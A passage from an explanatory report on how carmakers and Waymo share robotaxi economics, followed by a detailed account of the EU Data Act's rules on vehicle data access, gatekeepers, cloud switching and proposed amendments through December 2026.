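A supplier earning $3,000 on each robotaxi would have to sell more than three million to earn what GM spent on Cruise. Hyundai and Toyota avoid a loss of that size by selling cars to Waymo. But they also give up most of the income if robotaxis succeed, because they are paid once for each car, while Waymo collects fares for as long as the car runs.

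Much of the damage to Cruise came from how it handled the accident, so its failure doesn't prove that a carmaker can't run robotaxis. A more careful company might have kept its permits, but it would still have needed a great deal of money and patience. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in a single round in October 2024, fifteen years after Google began the project, and Alphabet can bear such costs more easily than a carmaker whose profits depend on each year's sales.

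### How interchangeable the cars are

If Waymo can put its system in any suitable car, carmakers will have to compete mainly on price. Waymo's head of engineering said the company designed the sixth-generation system for "multiple vehicle platforms", according to *Waymo's next-gen robotaxi is ready for passengers* (2026). Waymo already uses the system in the Ojai and is adding it to the Ioniq 5. Passengers will notice legroom and automatic doors, but several carmakers can provide both.

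Waymo can change suppliers between vehicle generations, but adapting a new model takes too long for it to switch during a price dispute. Hyundai needed about two years from the announcement to reach commercial deliveries, even though the Ioniq 5 was already on sale. Toyota's first test fleet will come about two years after its preliminary agreement. Waymo announced the Zeekr vehicle in late 2021 and began offering rides in it to selected passengers in 2026, though it was also developing a new vehicle and a new driving system in that time.

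Neither company has published the cost of adapting a car, but an invented example shows why a second model matters. Suppose Waymo needs another 40,000 cars and would have to spend $300 million to prepare a new model. Hyundai could raise its price by up to $7,500 per car before switching became cheaper. If Toyota's car were already approved and in production, and moving the order cost $50 million, that limit would fall to $1,250. Buying from several carmakers brings Waymo closer to the second case, provided the other factories can build the extra cars.

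Carmakers also have some bargaining power. Lampinen, in *Hyundai's new AV foundry wins Waymo order*, asked in 2024 what the deal would mean for Zeekr and for Motional, Hyundai's own robotaxi company. Zeekr and Motional have both kept their roles, so neither Waymo nor Hyundai has become dependent on the other. Rivian, Lucid and Stellantis have also announced deals to supply vehicles to Uber or other robotaxi partners. These deals create more competition for Hyundai but show that Waymo is not the only possible customer. A carmaker with a reliable, approved car and spare factory capacity could do well if several robotaxi companies try to expand at once.

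### Motional and other larger roles for carmakers

Hyundai has kept a larger role through Motional, which it founded with the American parts supplier Aptiv in 2020. In 2024 it invested about $1 billion in the company and increased its stake. Motional develops the driving system and uses Hyundai's Ioniq 5, so Hyundai makes the car and has a stake in the software. Motional began offering paid driverless rides in Las Vegas in December 2026, as Dnistran reported in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*.

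Passengers book those rides through Uber, so Hyundai still doesn't control the customer account. Motional started with only a handful of cars, while Waymo has thousands. Motional gives Hyundai an alternative to Waymo's software, but it can't yet use tens of thousands of Ioniq 5s. Hyundai may also find it hard to keep paying for Motional. In *Hyundai Motor's tech bets face headwinds as core business loses steam*, Lee (2026) reported in October that falling profits from ordinary cars were putting pressure on Hyundai's spending on automated driving, which is years away from producing earnings.

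Mercedes-Benz has chosen a position between the two. It plans to offer driverless luxury cars with Nvidia, but the cars still had no launch date in October 2026. Because passengers would be paying extra to ride in an S-Class, they would know that Mercedes made the car.

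## The EU Data Act and control of vehicle data

Most contracts that divide a car's data between carmakers and technology companies are secret, and drivers have no say in them. On 12 September 2025, the Data Act began to apply, giving drivers in the European Union a legal right to much of this data. The Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), covers connected products from tractors to home appliances, and also gives cloud customers a right to switch providers. Its rules are general, so the European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025) explains how they apply to cars. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

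### Users, data holders and third parties

Under the Data Act, a car's user is anyone who owns it, rents or leases it under a contract, or receives a digital service connected with it. A car can have several users at once, such as a leasing company and its customer. Someone who borrows a friend's car is not normally a user, but has rights over their own personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

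The data holder is the company that has the right or duty to use and share the data, which is normally the carmaker. A cloud provider that only stores personal data on the carmaker's behalf is not a data holder. Volkswagen drivers would therefore send their requests to Volkswagen, even if Amazon or Microsoft stores the data.

A technology company can be a data holder for a service it runs itself. The Commission's examples of services covered by the Act include navigation that uses the battery level to suggest charging stations on the dashboard. If Google provides that service directly to the driver, it may well have to hand over some of the data the service produces. The Act also covers voice assistants, but only when the driver uses them to operate the car, so it applies to a request to turn up the heating but not to a question about football results.

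A third party is usually a business, such as a garage, insurer or fleet manager, that receives data at the user's request.

### A battery check at an independent garage

Suppose an electric car no longer goes as far on a full charge, and its owner wants an independent garage to look at the battery. Through the carmaker's app, the owner asks the carmaker to send the garage the battery data. The carmaker may check that the request comes from the user, but can't demand more information than it needs for that. It then has to send the data without undue delay, along with whatever the garage needs to interpret them. The data must be as good as the carmaker's own, which the Commission takes to mean that the carmaker can't give an independent garage worse data than it gives an authorised dealer.

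| Battery information | Does the carmaker have to share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Charge level, voltage and cell temperature | Yes | They are measurements |
| Charging status and fault codes | Yes | They describe the battery's present condition |
| Energy used per 100 km | Yes | It takes only simple arithmetic |
| Forecast of when the battery will fail | Usually not | A prediction is new information |
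| Score for economical driving | No | It comes from the carmaker's own analysis |
| Readings the car deletes at once | No | Nobody can retrieve them |

The carmaker must share measurements, even if it needed complicated software to clean them up, but it can keep the conclusions its software draws from them. The battery's state of health, meaning how much of its original capacity is left, is harder to classify. It describes the battery's present condition, but a carmaker may estimate it with its own model from months of charging records. The Commission's guidance does not list it. The EU's revised Renewable Energy Directive has separate rules for sharing battery data, including state of health, so a garage may not need the Data Act to get that figure.

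Carmakers also influence how much data there is to share, because they design the cars. They have to share the data their servers receive and the data they could easily retrieve, but they don't have to build cars that store or send every reading. The Commission only encourages them to consider independent garages when they decide which data should leave the car.

The owner pays nothing for the data, but the carmaker may charge the garage. A small or medium-sized garage that doesn't belong to a larger group pays no more than the cost of preparing, storing and sending the data. A large chain may also have to pay a margin and part of the cost of collecting the data. If preparing, storing and sending the battery data costs €3, for example, the small garage would pay at most €3, while the chain might pay €5. The carmaker has to explain how it set the price, and can't charge similar chains different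 amounts without an objective reason.

A carmaker can't refuse to share data just because it contains trade secrets. If the battery data would reveal something confidential about the cells, the carmaker has to identify it and try to agree with the garage on safeguards, such as a confidentiality agreement. It can withhold the secret data if they can't agree or if the garage doesn't follow the agreed safeguards. It can refuse outright only in exceptional cases, if it shows that disclosure would very probably cause it serious economic damage despite the safeguards. In both cases, it has to give written reasons and notify the national authority, and the owner or the garage can challenge the decision.

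Safety is a narrower ground for restricting access. The carmaker and the user may agree in their contract to limit access to data if sharing could undermine the car's legally required security and seriously endanger people. Sharing battery cell temperatures seems unlikely to do that.

The garage may use the data only for the purpose it agreed with the owner, and must delete them when it no longer needs them. It can use them to compete with the carmaker's own repair service, but not to develop a competing car.

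### Rights without an owner

The Act doesn't make anyone the owner of vehicle data. In its preamble, the European Union prefers rights of access and use to exclusive rights, partly because the manufacturer and the user both help create the data. It also notes that manufacturers decide what data a product generates "despite having no legal right to those data". Nobody has exclusive control over a car's battery reading, for example. The car's user can see and share it, the carmaker can use it under certain conditions, and a garage can use it for a repair. If the reading reveals something about a person, that person also has rights over it, whether or not they own the car.

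A carmaker needs a contract with the user before it can use even non-personal data, such as a component's temperature that it can't link to anyone. It can include the terms in the agreement for the car's connected services, which the buyer may sign at the dealership. The terms must make clear how the carmaker intends to use the data, and it can't change them without the user's informed agreement. Someone who buys the car second-hand becomes a new user, so the carmaker presumably needs a new contract. For personal data, which include much of what a car records, it needs a legal basis under the GDPR instead.

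Under the Data Act, a carmaker may pass non-personal data from the car to other companies only to fulfil its contract with the user. If Mercedes-Benz wanted to give Nvidia such data to train driving software, it would need customer terms that allowed this, as well as a contract with Nvidia. This may not be much of an obstacle in practice, because few buyers will refuse to buy a car over a data clause, and the carmaker can write the clause broadly as long as it is clear and fair.

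### The bar on gatekeepers

Under the Digital Markets Act, the EU has designated several large digital companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and ByteDance, as gatekeepers because they control important routes between businesses and users. The Data Act bars gatekeepers from receiving data as third parties. Gatekeepers can't pay or encourage drivers to request data for them, or accept data that drivers have obtained through a request. The garage can't pass the battery data to Google either, although it may store the data in Google's cloud.

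A driver who wants a navigation app to plan charging stops with live battery data can require the carmaker to send the data to TomTom. The driver has no such right for Google Maps, so Google needs an agreement with the carmaker.

The Act still allows such an agreement, since under its preamble voluntary agreements between gatekeepers and data holders "remain unaffected". Renault can therefore keep supplying the battery level to Google Maps if its contract with the user covers this and it has a legal basis for sharing any personal data.

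In the United States, car data already reach large technology companies without any right of access. Researchers from Northeastern University and Consumer Reports found that 28 of 30 car apps shared data with at least one advertising or analytics company (Smalley, 2026, *Automakers routinely share personally identifiable connected-car data with third parties, report says*). European carmakers face stricter privacy law, so their apps may well share less.

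The Data Act's bar on Google receiving vehicle data at a driver's request probably does more for carmakers' bargaining power than for drivers' privacy. Without it, Google could get data from a reluctant carmaker by asking drivers to approve the transfer in an app. Now Google has to negotiate with the carmaker, which can ask for something in return, such as a lower licence fee. A carmaker that can't sell its cars without Google Maps gains less, because it will probably accept Google's terms anyway. Drivers who want Google to have their data can't require the carmaker to send it.

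### Leaving a cloud provider

Carmakers also have rights under the Act as customers of cloud providers. A cloud contract must let the customer start moving to another provider with at most two months' notice. The move should then take no more than 30 days, or up to seven months if the provider can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer can extend the period once. During the move, the provider must keep the service running and give reasonable help.

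From 12 January 2027, cloud providers may not charge customers for switching, including for transferring data out. Until then, they can charge only what the switch costs them. Providers can still charge for the ordinary service until the contract ends, and a fixed-term contract may include a proportionate penalty for leaving early. A carmaker that uses two clouds side by side may still have to pay the cost of moving data between them, so keeping a duplicate system ready for outages won't necessarily become cheaper.

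The ban on transfer fees will have a limited effect, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft announced in early 2024 that they would waive the fees for customers who left completely, and because the fees are a small part of the cost of leaving. Suppose, with invented figures, that a carmaker stores five million gigabytes and would pay €0.05 per gigabyte to transfer them, or €250,000. Its programs use databases and message queues that only its present provider sells. If 60 engineers need a year to rewrite and test the programs, at €10,000 per engineer per month, that costs €7.2 million. Running both clouds for three months during the change costs another €3 million. Free transfer lowers the total from €10.45 million to €10.2 million, or by about 2%.

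The Act does much less about the other 98%. For basic services, such as servers and networks, the old provider has to help the customer achieve comparable results in the new cloud. For more specialised services, such as databases and AI tools, it has to offer open interfaces and export the customer's data in a usable format, but it doesn't have to rebuild anything in the competitor's cloud. Volkswagen's factory platform relies on many of Amazon's specialised services. The ban on switching charges also doesn't apply to services that a provider built mainly for one customer and doesn't sell widely.

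### The dispute over vehicle functions

Many services need access to a car's functions as well as its data. A garage may have to reset a control unit, a car-sharing company wants to unlock the doors remotely, and an insurer might want to show a message on the dashboard. As the Commission points out in its guidance, the Data Act has no rules on access to such functions, or to the car's screen and computing power.

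Repair law partly fills this gap. Fiat Chrysler had required independent garages to register and connect to its server before they could do more than read data through the diagnostic port. In October 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that carmakers can't add their own conditions to those in the EU's vehicle approval rules. New rules on repair and maintenance information have since taken effect, but a German garage association warned that workshops still need to be able to use their legal rights in practice, according to Autohaus' *Freie Werkstätten im Nachteil*.

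Independent repairers want a law written specifically for vehicles. Autopromotec, an Italian trade fair for garage equipment, reported that a group of independent service providers sees the Data Act as a first step towards such a law, fears that authorities will enforce the Act too leniently, and opposes any weakening of it.

Some suppliers side with the repairers because they sell parts and tools to garages as well as carmakers. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, belongs to the same group and welcomed the Act in *Guidance on vehicle data brings fair competition closer*. The European Rubber Journal's *ETRMA welcomes EU guidance on vehicle data act* (2025) reports that ETRMA, the tyre makers' association, called for vehicle-specific legislation on the day the Commission published its guidance.

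Insurers have also supported a separate law. They want driving data to set premiums, and some carmakers sell insurance themselves. *One year of the Data Act* (2026), an announcement by the parts distributors' association FIGIEFA, lists the head of Insurance Europe as the opening speaker at an October 2026 meeting on how to complement the Act. At the same meeting, Caruso, a marketplace for vehicle data, was to review how more than 25 carmakers were applying the Act.

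Carmakers, through their association ACEA, have opposed a separate law and warned that opening the car's systems to outsiders would create safety and security risks. The risks are real, because a company that can unlock doors or reset a control unit can do so at the wrong moment. But carmakers also have a commercial reason to refuse access, because they compete with many of the companies that want it. A law could address part of the safety objection by, for example, allowing certain commands only while the car is parked.

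Technology companies have campaigned mainly about the general rules. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents the industry, wants data sharing to be voluntary by default, with codes of conduct for each sector. This would leave little room for a compulsory vehicle law. DIGITALEUROPE also wants to exempt all but the most basic cloud services from the switching rules. Carmakers would then lose their new switching rights for the services that are hardest to replace.

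### Amendments and enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission proposed changing the Data Act two months after it began to apply, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, carmakers and other data holders could also refuse a request for data if there is a high risk that trade secrets would reach companies in, or controlled from, countries that protect such secrets less well. A carmaker might use this to refuse a diagnostics company in Europe that has a foreign owner.

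National governments kept the new ground for refusal in their June 2026 draft, according to *Regulating Data* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons. But in the European Parliament, the draft opinion for the legal affairs committee would delete the new ground, and the one for the consumer protection committee would require evidence of a specific risk.

The same package would exempt customised cloud services from most of the switching rules under contracts signed by 12 September 2025. The exemption would last until the contract expired, but the ban on switching charges would still apply. It could cover parts of carmakers' older agreements, such as Volkswagen's with Microsoft, if the provider adapted most of the service to the carmaker's needs. Both draft opinions would delete the exemption because providers might relabel standard products as customised ones.

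EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). One aim of that position is to protect trade secrets, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), so none of these changes was law in December 2026.

Enforcement has started slowly. Germany's enforcement law took effect on 30 May 2026, more than eight months after the Act began to apply, and made the Federal Network Agency responsible for complaints. Simmons & Simmons mentioned no court rulings or fines under the Act in an overview that summer. This is weak evidence that there were none, since the overview covered only recent developments and a local court may have decided a case with little notice. It remains uncertain how the courts will treat disputed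 figures such as a battery's state of health.

There is also no clear public evidence that the Act has changed bargaining between carmakers and cloud providers. The large providers cut transfer fees for customers in general, so carmakers did not have to negotiate for the cuts. Stellantis signed its five-year agreement with Microsoft seven months after the switching rules began to apply, but the companies did not publish the price or the terms for leaving. The Commission's investigation of the cloud market under the Digital Markets Act may provide more information. It covers prices, contract terms and how well different clouds work together, and the Commission plans to publish its final report by May 2027.
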